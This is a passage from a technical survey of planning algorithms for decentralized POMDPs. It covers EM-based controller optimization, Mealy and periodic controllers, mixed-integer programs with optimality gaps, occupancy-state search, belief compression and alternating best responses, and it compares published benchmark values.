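The messages grow exponentially with the number of agents because they cover every combination of nodes. Kumar and colleagues first presented an extension that avoids this in *Scalable Multiagent Planning using Probabilistic Inference* (2011). It applies when the team's value is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few agents. The planner computes messages separately for each part and adds up the resulting counts N for each agent. The computation per iteration then grows exponentially only with the number of agents in the largest part, and an iteration still cannot lower the value.

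They tested the method on sensor networks. Two neighbouring sensors earn a reward of 80 if they scan a target's location at the same time, and a failed scan carries a penalty of 1. Scanning drains the battery, and recharging it also carries a penalty of 1. With 20 sensors, two-node controllers reached a value of 3,585 and five-node controllers reached 4,154, which is 49 per cent of an upper bound that assumes the sensors detect every target at every step. Iterations took 5 seconds for two nodes and 171 seconds for five on eight processor cores.

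Snopt could handle only the smallest network, with five sensors. With three battery levels and four nodes per sensor, it reached a solution value of 1,025 in 1,078 seconds, while EM reached 1,062 in 107 seconds. With two battery levels, snopt stopped at 140 and EM reached 710. Larger versions needed more than the 2 GB of memory available to snopt.

If the value does not split into such parts, the planner can approximate the messages. *Efficient Planning for Factored Infinite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs* (Pajarinen and Peltonen, 2011) does this with computation that is polynomial in the number of agents and state variables. Kumar and colleagues point out that, with this approximation, the value may fall from one iteration to the next.

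### Actions that depend on the latest observation

The controllers described so far are Moore machines, in which the current node alone determines the action or its probabilities. In a Mealy machine, the action also depends on the latest observation. *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, 2010) proposed Mealy machines for both single agents and teams. In node q, after observing o, the agent jointly chooses action a and next node q′ with probability P(q′, a | q, o). At the first step, a dummy observation takes the place of o.

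Consider an agent in the box-pushing problem that follows these rules:

| Agent sees | Action |
|---|---|
| Empty square | Move forward |
| Small or large box | Move forward |
| Wall | Turn left |
| Other agent | Stay |

A Mealy machine needs only one node for this policy, because the agent has nothing to remember. A Moore machine needs three, one for each action, and uses each observation to move to the right node. One Moore node per action is enough for a reactive policy, although Amato and colleagues say that it needs one per observation. More generally, a Moore machine may need up to |A| times as many nodes as an equivalent Mealy machine.

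A Mealy machine never needs more nodes than a Moore machine, because it can imitate the Moore machine by using the observation to pick the next node and then taking that node's action.

The drawback is that the value now depends on the latest observations as well as on nodes and states:

V(q, o, s) = Σ P(q′, a | q, o) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) O(o′ | s′, a) V(q′, o′, s′) ]

For a team, q, o and a stand for all agents' nodes, observations and actions, and P(q′, a | q, o) is a product with one factor per agent. With one node per agent, box pushing would have 25 × 100 = 2,500 value variables instead of 100, but the planner can leave out the many pairs of a state and an observation that can never occur. If the state determines what both agents observe, only 100 pairs remain.

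The planner can also discard an action after a given observation if its best possible value is no higher than another action's guaranteed value in every state that could have produced the observation. For example, an agent facing a wall probably does not need to consider moving forward.

Amato and colleagues solved both kinds of nonlinear program with snopt and averaged ten runs. A dash means that the solver could not handle the program, or that they reported no result:

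| Nodes per agent | Grid, Mealy | Grid, Moore | Box pushing, Mealy | Box pushing, Moore | Mars rovers, Mealy | Mars rovers, Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 3.58 | 123.46 | −1.58 | 18.92 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.83 | 124.20 | 31.97 | 19.17 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 5.23 | 133.67 | 46.28 | 19.67 | – |
| 4 | 6.05 | 5.62 | 143.14 | 50.64 | – | – |
| 5 | 6.13 | 5.66 | – | – | – | – |

On the two larger problems, a one-node Mealy controller outperformed the largest Moore controller that snopt could solve for. The four-node Mealy program for box pushing took 774 seconds instead of 5,176. An agent's latest observation is very informative in these problems, whereas a single sound in the tiger problem is weak evidence. In a later test on the tiger problem, a four-node Mealy controller reached only −1.49, about the same as a 19-node Moore controller.

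### Controllers with repeating layers

In *Periodic Finite State Controllers for Efficient POMDP and DEC-POMDP Planning* (2011), Pajarinen and Peltonen arranged the nodes in layers. An agent can move only from one layer to the next, and from the last layer back to the first, so all agents are in the same layer at each step.

With M layers of W nodes each, two agents have only M·W² possible pairs of nodes instead of (M·W)². For the tiger problem with 30 layers of ten nodes, this cuts the number of value equations from 180,000 to 6,000. The computation needed for EM's messages grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas in an ordinary controller it grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

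Such a controller is equivalent to one with W nodes and a correlation device that goes through M states in a fixed order. The layers give the team a shared clock, and each agent's node within the layer stores what that agent remembers of its observations.

The layers also make it easier to find a good starting controller. Pajarinen and Peltonen first build a plan for a finite number of steps, working backwards from the last. At each step they create nodes for sampled beliefs and choose each node's action and next nodes. They then compute the probability of each combination of nodes and states, and go back through the layers, improving one agent's nodes at a time. If a layer contains two identical nodes, Pajarinen and Peltonen redirect all transitions to one and reuse the other for a new belief. Finally, they connect the last layer to the first and repeat the improvement for an infinite horizon.

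The result is a deterministic controller. To improve it with EM, they add noise, since EM would otherwise leave it unchanged. Each run had a limit of two hours:

| Problem | Periodic, deterministic | Periodic, EM | Ordinary EM | Mealy, nonlinear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | 13.45 | 9.42 | −16.30 | −1.49 |
| Recycling robots | 31.84 | 31.80 | 31.50 | 31.93 |
| Meeting in a grid | 6.89 | 6.82 | 6.80 | 6.13 |
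| Wireless network | −181.24 | −218.90 | −175.40 | −296.50 |
| Box pushing | 148.65 | 106.68 | 43.33 | 143.14 |
| Mars rovers | 24.13 | 18.13 | 17.75 | 19.67 |

The deterministic controllers did especially well on the tiger problem, where earlier methods had not scored above zero without assuming that the task has a goal. The controllers took 202 seconds to compute. Each agent's had 300 nodes, ten in each of 30 layers, which made them far larger than the controllers they beat.

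On all six problems, the deterministic version did better than the periodic EM version, even though stochastic controllers include deterministic ones as a special case. The comparison was uneven, because EM had only ten layers and usually fewer nodes in each. Still, it suggests that size and a good starting point mattered more than randomness. The deterministic method is not guaranteed to converge for an infinite horizon, because it approximates the values of later cycles.

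### EM from sampled histories

The message formulas require a full model. *Monte-Carlo Expectation Maximization for Decentralized POMDPs* (Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings, 2013) instead estimates the counts from simulated histories, so the computation does not need to go through all the states. The first τ steps of a history get the weight (1 − γ)γ^τ R̂, where R̂ is the scaled reward at the end of those steps. Each choice made in those steps adds this weight to its count, and the new probability of a choice is its share of the total.

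With purely random sampling, a large team may almost never find a joint action that earns any reward. Wu and colleagues therefore had agents take actions from a separate heuristic policy 10 per cent of the time, steered them towards rarely visited nodes, and corrected the weights for both changes.

On box pushing, the sampled method reached a value of 59.8 in 32 seconds, compared with 39.8 in 1,320 seconds for EM with the full model. On the Mars rovers it was about 50 times as fast but did worse, with a value of 7.65 against 9.96. It also improved the result on the tiger problem from −20 to −10.9. Wu and colleagues kept the best of ten restarts.

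Their largest test was a 50-by-50 grid of traffic lights, with one agent at each intersection. A car gets through only if every light along its path is open at the same time, so the agents must coordinate. Within 20 iterations, the 2,500 agents matched a hand-coded policy that used the full state, while plain sampling achieved nothing.

These experiments needed more prior knowledge than the term "model-free" suggests. The heuristic for the traffic problem was that same hand-coded policy. For the standard benchmarks, it was the solution of the underlying MDP. Wu and colleagues computed this solution with value iteration, which requires the transition probabilities and rewards.

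### Letting the data choose the number of nodes

All these methods require the planner to choose the number of nodes in advance. Liu, Amato and colleagues (2015), in *Stick-Breaking Policy Learning in Dec-POMDPs*, let this number depend on the data. They place a prior distribution on the controller's transition probabilities that allows infinitely many nodes but favours using few.

The prior works like breaking a stick of length 1. The length of the first piece is the probability of moving to node 1. A random fraction of what remains goes to node 2, and so on:

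P(node j) = vⱼ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vⱼ₋₁)

If the first three fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the first three nodes get probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for all the others. Each combination of node, action and observation has its own stick. Each fraction vⱼ has a beta distribution, with parameters that make short lists of nodes more likely.

The algorithm starts from recorded histories of actions, observations and rewards. It reweights each reward by how likely the new controllers are to choose the recorded actions, compared with the policy that produced them. It then combines this estimate of value with the prior, as Bayes' rule does with a likelihood. Since the exact result is impractical to compute, the algorithm uses a variational approximation that treats the agents' controllers as independent. As in EM, each iteration distributes the rewards over the choices that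 preceded them. It then adds each choice's share to the parameters of the prior. A node counts as used if it receives any reward.

For the Mars rovers, Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm 300 recorded histories and a maximum of 50 nodes, of which it used about five. Ordinary EM did poorly with too few nodes, because they could not represent a good policy, and with too many, because they overfitted the data. Even with the right number, its results varied widely from run to run.

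Liu and colleagues report higher values than the sampled EM method on all five benchmarks, but this comparison fixed the number of iterations. With equal running time, the outcome was mixed:

| Problem | Sampled EM | Stick-breaking, same time | Stick-breaking, fixed iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | −32.31 | −19.42 | −18.63 |
| Broadcast channel | 9.15 | 9.27 | 9.20 |
| Recycling robots | 30.78 | 25.16 | 31.26 |
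| Box pushing | 59.95 | 58.27 | 77.65 |
| Mars rovers | 8.16 | 15.20 | 20.62 |

The algorithm also handled a traffic grid with 100 agents. After a few iterations, it did better than sampled EM, even without the hand-coded heuristic, and it used fewer nodes.

### EM on the value function

*Solving DEC-POMDPs by Expectation Maximization of Value Functions* (Song, Liao and Carin, 2016) drops the imaginary random horizon. Its algorithm, PIEM, computes the joint controller's values from the usual linear equations and uses EM only to improve the probabilities. For one node of one agent, it expresses the value from the starting belief as a sum of products of action probabilities, transition probabilities and constants. EM then increases this sum, using formulas like those above but without forward and backward messages. This reduces the computation in the improvement step by about a factor of N.

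Song and colleagues prove that the improvement step never lowers its objective. But the objective holds the values from the second step on fixed and evaluates the node only at the starting belief, so the true value of the new controller can fall.

In the single-agent two-state problem, for example, a one-node controller that flips a fair coin has a value of 0 from either state. If the agent starts in state 1, choosing A₁ earns 10 at the first step, and the old controller's value after that is 0. The improvement step therefore favours A₁. If this step runs to convergence, the agent always chooses A₁ and the true value drops to −80. Even five iterations, the number Song and colleagues used in their experiments, lower the value to about −14.7. Kumar and Zilberstein's updates avoid this mistake because the forward messages cover every later visit to the node.

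Starting from layered controllers like those of Pajarinen and Peltonen, PIEM beat both ordinary and periodic EM on every benchmark where all three had results. It reached values of 12.97 on the tiger problem, −162.3 on the wireless network and 138.4 on box pushing. Song and colleagues attribute its advantage over periodic EM largely to speed, which allowed more nodes within the two-hour limit. They do not report how much of the value came from the starting controllers alone.

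On box pushing, PIEM was still far behind FB-HSVI, a search method with bounded error, which reached 224.4. This exceeds the upper bound of 183.9 for a central planner, so the two numbers must be for different versions of the problem.

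## Optimal deterministic controllers and bounds on the remaining gap, 2005 to 2016

A local solver does not show how much better another controller might be. To find out, a planner needs an upper bound on what any controller could achieve. The first methods to provide one considered only deterministic controllers, because there are finitely many of any given size.

### Best-first search

In 2005, Szer and Charpillet's *An Optimal Best-First Search Algorithm for Solving Infinite Horizon DEC-POMDPs* presented the first algorithm guaranteed to find the best deterministic joint controller of a given size. The algorithm starts with empty controller tables and fills in one entry at a time. For each partly filled joint controller, it calculates an upper bound on the value of any completed version, and it always continues with the partial controller that has the highest bound.

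As in Meuleau and colleagues' search for a single agent, the estimate can be the value the team would get if a planner who sees the state and every agent's node made the missing choices at each step. A complete controller has no missing choices, so its estimate is its true value. The search stops when a complete controller has the highest estimate, because no remaining partial controller can be completed into a better one.

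The two-agent, two-state problem with one node per agent illustrates this. With R = 10, γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the estimate for the empty controller is 100, because a planner who sees the state would earn 10 at every step. If agent 1 always chooses A, the team can earn 10 once but then can never leave state 2, so the estimate drops to −80. If agent 1 always chooses B, the estimate is −100. The search therefore continues with A, finds that the team's value is −80 when both agents always choose A, and stops without examining any controller in which agent 1 chooses B.

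The search must keep every unfinished controller that might still turn out best, and their number grows very quickly. The tiger problem has about 390 million deterministic joint controllers with three nodes per agent, and 28 trillion with four. In 2010 experiments by Amato and colleagues, best-first search could handle three nodes per agent on the tiger and recycling problems within eight hours.

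On box pushing, the method could handle only one node per agent. It took 1,696 seconds to find a value of −2, which the team can get by never moving. Only 16 deterministic joint controllers of this size exist, and each can be evaluated by solving 100 linear equations, so most of the time probably went into calculating estimates.

### A program that counts visits

Kumar, Mostafa and Zilberstein (2016), in *Dual formulations for optimizing Dec-POMDP controllers*, turned the same search into a mixed-integer program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for these programs are highly developed and output an upper bound while they run.

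The starting point is a standard way of solving an MDP. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The planner maximizes Σ R(s, a) x(s, a) subject to

Σ x(s′, a) = b₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′

with no x below zero. The first sum runs over actions, and the second over states and actions. The constraint requires that the visits to s′ equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Everything is linear because the policy does not appear separately. The planner reads it off afterwards from the share of visits to s in which the agent takes each action.

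For a team, the frequencies must also record the nodes. Let x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂) count the visits in which the agents are in nodes q₁ and q₂, the state is s, and they take actions a₁ and a₂. Let x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂, o₁→q₁′, o₂→q₂′) count those visits in which agent 1 would also move to q₁′ on observing o₁, and agent 2 to q₂′ on observing o₂. The planner maximizes

Σ R(s, a₁, a₂) x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂)

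subject to

Σ x(q₁′, q₂′, s′, a₁, a₂) = b₀(q₁′, q₂′, s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂, o₁→q₁′, o₂→q₂′), for every q₁′, q₂′ and s′

Σ x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂, o₁→q₁′, o₂→q₂′) = x(q₁, q₂, s, a₁, a₂), for every combination on the right and every o₁ and o₂

In the first constraint, the left-hand sum runs over both actions, and the right-hand sum runs over the old nodes and state, both actions, and both observations. In the second, the sum runs over both next nodes.

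These constraints alone would let each agent's behaviour depend on the hidden state and on its partner's node. To prevent this, the program has a binary variable d(a₁ | q₁) for each action in each node, equal to 1 if agent 1 takes that action there and 0 otherwise. Let x(q₁) be the total number of visits to q₁, and x(q₁, a₁) the number in which agent 1 takes a₁. The natural requirement is x(q₁, a₁) = x(q₁) d(a₁ | q₁), but this multiplies two unknowns. Kumar and colleagues replace it with a linear inequality:

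x(q₁) − x(q₁, a₁) ≤ (1 − d(a₁ | q₁)) / (1 − γ)

If d is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so every visit to q₁ must include action a₁. No visits are then left for the other actions. If d is 0, the right-hand side is 1/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted number of steps in the whole task. No node can have more visits than that, so the inequality has no effect. A similar one covers the transitions:

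x(q₁) − x(q₁, o₁→q₁′) ≤ (1 − d(q₁′ | q₁, o₁)) / (1 − γ)

For each node, the d's for actions must add up to 1, and the d's for next nodes must add up to 1 after each observation. Agent 2 has the same constraints.

This method requires deterministic controllers, whose choices cannot be correlated because each is certain. The inequalities restrict each agent's choices separately, so they would allow hidden correlation between random choices, a problem that also arose in the nonlinear programs of 2006 and 2007.

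### The optimality gap

A solver first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the program linear and gives an upper bound. It then fixes one binary variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and solves the linear program again in each. The optimality gap is the difference between the highest remaining bound and the value of the best controller found so far. Solvers usually report it as a percentage of that controller's value.

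In the two-agent, two-state problem, the relaxed program gives an upper bound of 100. If the solver has already found "always A", which has a value of −80, the gap is 180. Fixing agent 1's action gives bounds of −80 and −100 in the two branches, which closes the gap and proves that −80 is the best deterministic value. If a solver runs out of time with a controller of value 20 and a bound of 25, the bound still guarantees that no deterministic controller of that size has a value above 25.

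The program can be large. With three nodes per agent, it has 54 binary variables for the tiger problem and 114 for box pushing. The tiger problem needs about 5,800 of the most detailed visit counts, and box pushing needs 3.24 million.

Kumar and colleagues therefore restricted the controllers further by assigning each node to one observation, so that an agent can enter the node only after making that observation. The smallest such controller has a start node and one node per observation, which makes it reactive. For each of the seven test problems, the solver found a reactive controller and proved that no other reactive controller does better.

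The planner then adds memory by splitting one node at a time. It picks the node with the highest product of visit frequency and uncertainty about the state when the agent is there. The solver sets the two copies' actions and outgoing transitions, and divides the incoming transitions between them. Everything else stays fixed, so the proof of optimality does not extend to the enlarged controller as a whole.

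The table compares the results with the periodic controllers of Pajarinen and Peltonen:

| Problem | Nodes per agent | Value | Time | Periodic, value | Periodic, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | 7 | 13.4 | 4.2 s | 13.4 | 202 s |
| Recycling robots | 3 | 31.9 | 1.1 s | 31.8 | 77 s |
| Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid | 10 | 5.8 | 4.4 s | 4.64 | 9,714 s |
| Box pushing | 7 and 8 | 181.2 | 6.2 s | 148.6 | 5,675 s |
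| Mars rovers | 9 | 23.8 | 20.2 s | 24.1 | 6,088 s |
| Wireless network | 8 and 7 | −184.1 | 18.2 s | −181.2 | 6,492 s |

The times come from different computers, but hardware alone can't explain such large differences. The controllers are also far smaller. On the tiger problem, a controller with seven nodes per agent did as well as a periodic controller with 300. Splitting nodes helped only on the tiger, box-pushing and wireless problems. On the others, the final controller was still reactive.

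Kumar and colleagues also compared the solver with an earlier branch-and-bound search by Amato and Zilberstein, using the same hand-designed controller structures. The solver took 4 seconds on the tiger problem and 5 seconds on box pushing, while the earlier search took 127 and 4,974 seconds.

### Planning on occupancy states

The best controller of a fixed size may still perform far below what the team could achieve with more memory. To bound that loss, a planner has to consider joint policies of every size. In 2013, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues showed how to do this for a finite horizon in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*. They gave the full theory in a longer 2016 article with the same title.

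Their method looks at the problem from the position of a central planner who knows every agent's policy but sees none of the observations. At step t, this planner can calculate the probability ξₜ(s, h₁, h₂) that the environment is in state s and the agents have histories h₁ and h₂. This distribution is the occupancy state. The planner's "action" is a decision rule for each agent, which assigns an action to each of that agent's possible histories. If the rules assign a₁ to h₁ and a₂ to h₂, the next occupancy state is

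ξₜ₊₁(s′, h₁a₁o₁, h₂a₂o₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) ξₜ(s, h₁, h₂)

where the sum runs over s, and h₁a₁o₁ is the history h₁ followed by action a₁ and observation o₁. Histories with any other action have probability zero. The process involves no chance from the planner's position, since the present distribution and the chosen rules determine the next one. The planner therefore faces an MDP with deterministic transitions and infinitely many possible states.

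Suppose both agents in the tiger problem listen once. The probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents hear it there is 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.361. The probability that it is on the left and only the first agent hears it there is 0.064, and the same is true for the second agent. The probability that it is on the left but both hear it on the right is 0.011. These probabilities are the same if left and right are swapped.

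The planner can now compare decision rules. The team earns 20 if both agents open the treasure door, −100 if they open different doors, and −50 if both open the tiger's. If each agent opens the door away from the sound it heard, the expected reward is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.255 × 100 − 0.0225 × 50 = −12.2, whereas listening again gives a reward of −2. After a second round of listening, a better rule is for each agent to open a door if the two sounds it heard agreed and otherwise to listen. The expected reward for that step is then 9.19, and subtracting 2 for each earlier round of listening gives a three-step total of 5.19. The 2013 paper by Dibangoye and colleagues lists the three-step optimum as 5.2908, probably a misprint for 5.1908.

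For any fixed plan for the remaining steps, the expected reward is a weighted average over states and histories, so it is linear in the occupancy state. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Algorithms for single-agent POMDPs rely on the same property. A plan found for one occupancy state gives a lower bound at every other, and upper bounds at several occupancy states give an upper bound at any mixture of them.

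The algorithm, FB-HSVI, starts with an upper bound from agents that see the state and a lower bound from agents that ignore their observations. It then follows the rules that look best according to the upper bound, tightening both bounds along the way. It stops when the bounds are within a chosen ε of each other for the initial state distribution.

The algorithm also merges an agent's histories if they imply the same distribution over the state and the other agents' histories. In the tiger problem, for example, hearing "left, right" is equivalent to hearing "right, left" if both agents have only listened. In the experiments, the agents never had to distinguish histories by more than their last four actions and observations.

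With ε = 0.01, FB-HSVI solved the tiger problem for ten steps in 66 seconds, while the fastest earlier exact method had needed 347 seconds for five steps. FB-HSVI also solved the recycling problem for 100 steps in 3 seconds and box pushing for ten steps in 168 seconds. The rewards in these tests are undiscounted, so the resulting values are not comparable with those of infinite-horizon controllers.

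*Toward error-bounded algorithms for infinite-horizon DEC-POMDPs* (2011) described policy-iteration algorithms with provable error bounds for tasks that never end. In 2014, Dibangoye, Buffet and Charpillet extended the occupancy-state method to such tasks in *Error-Bounded Approximations for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decentralized POMDPs*, and bounded the errors from approximating the states and the choice of rules. Discounting lets the planner cut the task off after enough steps.

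### Belief compression

In *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs* (2013), MacDermed and Isbell limited each agent's memory to one of a fixed number of labels, instead of merging only equivalent histories. Each step has two phases. The agent first acts according to its label, then chooses a new label based on the old one and its latest observation. The second phase yields no reward and does not affect the environment. The planner discounts each phase by √γ, so that a full step is discounted by γ.

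A label is like a node, except that its meaning can change from step to step. The central planner works with a distribution over states and labels, which stays the same size however long the task lasts. At each phase, it must choose an action for every label of every agent. MacDermed and Isbell find the best choice with an integer program. In their experiments, more than 98 per cent of solutions were whole numbers even without the whole-number requirement. In the remaining cases, the requirement rules out solutions that the agents could carry out only with a mediator who learns their labels.

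Their values for up to five labels show how much memory each problem needs:

| Labels per agent | Tiger | Recycling robots | 2 × 2 grid | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.00 | 26.32 | 5.27 | 127.16 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 31.93 | 6.84 | 223.87 |
| 3 | 13.45 | 31.93 | 6.98 | 224.14 |
| 4 | 13.45 | 31.93 | 6.99 | – |
| 5 | 13.45 | 31.93 | 7.00 | – |

With one label, an agent cannot use its observations and can only follow a schedule. The value of 26.32 on the recycling problem is 5/(1 − 0.9²), which the robots would earn by fetching a large can at every other step and recharging in between. Three labels are enough for the best known value on the tiger problem because the agents also share a clock. A controller with three nodes could reach the same value with a correlation device that runs through its states in a fixed order, if the device had enough states.

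The number of combinations of states, observations and labels grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the method ran out of memory on larger problems. The Mars rovers problem, for example, did not fit into 8 GB.

### What each guarantee covers

Best-first search and the mixed-integer program each find a deterministic controller that is provably as good as any other of the same size and structure. They do not bound how much the team could gain from more nodes or from random choices. On the Mars rovers problem, the best reactive controller has a value of 23.8, while FB-HSVI reached 26.94.

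FB-HSVI's upper bound applies to every joint policy from the given start, and so to controllers of every size. It also covers teams with a correlation device, since Bernstein and colleagues proved that larger controllers can replace the device. Of the three bounds, only this one can show how far a locally optimized controller is from the best possible policy. It does not indicate how small a near-optimal controller could be.

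MacDermed and Isbell give no upper bound. They evaluated each policy in the original problem, so a team can achieve the values they report. But on most problems the search used a sample of 3,000 distributions and might have missed better policies. They conclude that their policies are near-optimal because extra labels brought little or no improvement, which is good evidence but not a proof.

### Published values by method

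Values can be compared only if they refer to the same problem. All the values in the next table are for γ = 0.9. The grid problem has two columns, one for the 2 × 2 version with 16 states and one for the 3 × 3 version with 81. The table leaves out EM's value of 62 on the recycling robots because it comes from a version with higher rewards. Most of the values appear in a comparison by Song and colleagues. A dash marks a missing value.

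| Method | Tiger | Recycling robots | 2 × 2 grid | 3 × 3 grid | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear program, Mealy controllers | −1.49 | 31.93 | 6.13 | 4.9 | 143.14 |
| EM, ordinary controllers | −16.30 | 31.50 | 6.80 | – | 43.33 |
| EM on the value function (PIEM) | 12.97 | 31.93 | – | 5.82 | 138.40 |
| Periodic controllers, deterministic | 13.45 | 31.84 | 6.89 | 4.64 | 148.65 |
| Mixed-integer program with node splitting | 13.4 | 31.9 | – | 5.8 | 181.2 |
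| Belief compression | 13.45 | 31.93 | 7.00 | – | 224.14 |
| Occupancy states (FB-HSVI) | 13.45 | 31.93 | – | 5.80 | 224.43 |
| Upper bound with shared observations | 59.82 | – | 7.13 | – | 183.94 |

Local methods had already found practically optimal policies for the recycling robots problem. On the tiger problem, ordinary EM was about 30 below the best value and the Mealy controllers were about 15 below. The upper bound was 59.82, so much better policies could still have existed. Four quite different methods then reached a value of about 13.45, and one of them has an error bound.

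The loose bound is still useful on the 2 × 2 grid, where the best value is within 0.14 of what a central planner could get with both agents' observations, and ordinary EM's value is within 0.33. On the 3 × 3 grid, PIEM's value is slightly above FB-HSVI's, which is possible because FB-HSVI guarantees only that its policy is within some error of the optimum.

The box-pushing column is harder to interpret because the upper bound is for a different version of the problem from the two highest values, although both versions have the same numbers of states, actions and observations. Kumar and colleagues compare their 181.2 directly with FB-HSVI's 224. If those two values are for the same version, the small controllers lose about a fifth of the achievable value.

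The table omits the wireless network problem because results for it use different discount factors. Kumar and colleagues count FB-HSVI's −144 as better than their own −184.1. But Song and colleagues point out that FB-HSVI used a discount factor of 0.9 on this problem, while the periodic-controller value that both papers include is for 0.99.

### Certainty or randomness

A provably optimal deterministic controller can have a lower value than a stochastic controller of the same size that has no optimality guarantee. In the two-agent, two-state problem with one node per agent, the best deterministic value is −80, while two agents that each choose action A with probability 0.54 get −49.3. On box pushing with one node, the optimal deterministic value, found by best-first search, was −2. The stochastic controllers found with Snopt averaged −1.58 without a correlation device and 6.27 with a two-state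 device.

Amato and colleagues saw the restriction to deterministic controllers as a drawback of best-first search, because a deterministic controller may need more nodes to match a stochastic one. Later results suggest that solvers can often handle the extra nodes. On the tiger problem, the mixed-integer program's seven-node deterministic controllers reached a value of 13.4, while the best stochastic controllers from the nonlinear program, with up to 19 nodes, had negative values. The larger stochastic controllers could have matched 13.4, but the solver did not find the right probabilities.

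A stochastic controller is therefore most useful when an agent has room for only a few nodes. A planner can combine the two approaches by starting a local solver from a certified deterministic controller and keeping the better of the starting and final controllers. This cannot lower the value, but it may not raise it either. In the two-state problem, for example, a solver that takes small uphill steps would stay at "always A". Proving how much randomness could add requires a global solver for the nonlinear program, which scales far worse to large problems.

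## Planning for one agent at a time and controllers taken from neural networks, 2021 to 2026

Occupancy-state planning and mixed-integer programs search for all the agents' policies together, so the search grows quickly with every added agent, action and observation. A planner can instead fix the controllers of all agents but one and look for the remaining agent's best response. This problem is a POMDP, which can be solved much faster. The planner repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent can improve.

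### The partner as part of the environment

Bounded backups already treat a fixed partner as part of the environment. Given agent 2's node, nothing else in its past affects the future, so agent 1 only has to track the state s and the node q₂. If agent 1 takes action a₁, the probability of the next state, agent 2's next node and agent 1's observation is

P(s′, q₂′, o₁ | s, q₂, a₁) = Σ P(a₂ | q₂) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂)

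where the sum runs over agent 2's actions and observations. The expected reward is Σ P(a₂ | q₂) R(s, a₁, a₂). Agent 1 can then update a belief over pairs by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′, q₂′) = Σ b(s, q₂) P(s′, q₂′, o₁ | s, q₂, a₁) / P(o₁ | b, a₁)

with the sum over s and q₂.

In the tiger problem, suppose agent 2 has the three-node controller described earlier, with which it listens until it hears the tiger on the left twice in a row and then opens the right-hand door. If agent 1 listens once and hears the tiger on the left, its belief is:

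| | Agent 2 in node 1 | Agent 2 in node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.1275 | 0.7225 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |

After a second sound from the left, agent 1 assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left and 0.70 to agent 2 being in node 3, where its next action is to open the right-hand door. The formula accounts for the tiger moving if agent 2 opens the door, because agent 2's node determines its action.

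Most POMDP software requires the probability of an observation to depend only on the action and the new hidden state. The pair (s′, q₂′) may not meet this condition if the agents' observations are correlated. Agent 2's old node then matters too, because the agent's move from q₂ to q₂′ is evidence of what it observed, and therefore of what agent 1 observed. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding agent 1's latest observation to the hidden state.

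The number of hidden states is then |S| · |Q₂| · |Ω₁|. For box pushing with a three-node partner, this gives 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500. A third agent with three nodes would raise it to 4,500, so the POMDP still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Many of these combinations can never occur, and leaving them out made the POMDPs about 50 times smaller on the 3 × 3 grid and five times smaller on the recycling robots. It made no difference on the tiger problem, where any sound can follow any state.

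### Alternating best responses

Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced alternating best responses for Dec-POMDPs in 2003, under the name JESP (joint equilibrium-based search for policies). They stored policies as trees, so the hidden state had to include the partner's whole observation history. In the tiger problem, that means 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. You and colleagues replaced the trees with controllers, whose number of nodes does not depend on the horizon. Their method, Inf-JESP, repeats four steps:

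1. Take the next agent and build its POMDP from the other agents' controllers.
2. Solve the POMDP approximately with SARSOP, a solver that plans for sampled beliefs reachable from the start. The result is a set of vectors. Each one gives a first action and the value of a plan from every hidden state.
3. Turn the vectors into a controller. The best vector at the starting belief becomes the start node. For each observation, update the belief and make the best vector there the next node. Continue until no new vectors appear.
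4. Compute the value of the new joint controller, and keep the change only if the value has risen.

The search stops when every agent in turn has failed to improve. If an observation has probability zero at a node, the planner sets the agent to stay in that node after receiving it. The planner needs a rule for this case because the observation may become possible once another agent's controller changes.

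Unlike bounded policy iteration, Inf-JESP replaces an agent's whole controller at once, and only the value from the start counts.

With a limit of K nodes, the search must end, because there are finitely many deterministic controllers and every accepted change raises the value. You and colleagues prove that it ends at a Nash equilibrium if every response is the best possible one. But finding the best K-node response is NP-hard, by Meuleau and colleagues' result for a single agent. In their experiments, You and colleagues therefore set no limit on the number of nodes and gave SARSOP five seconds per response. The search then ends near an equilibrium at best. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) defines this nearness as an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. In control theory, an exact equilibrium of a team is called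 person-by-person optimal, the term used in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026).

### Poor equilibria and where the search starts

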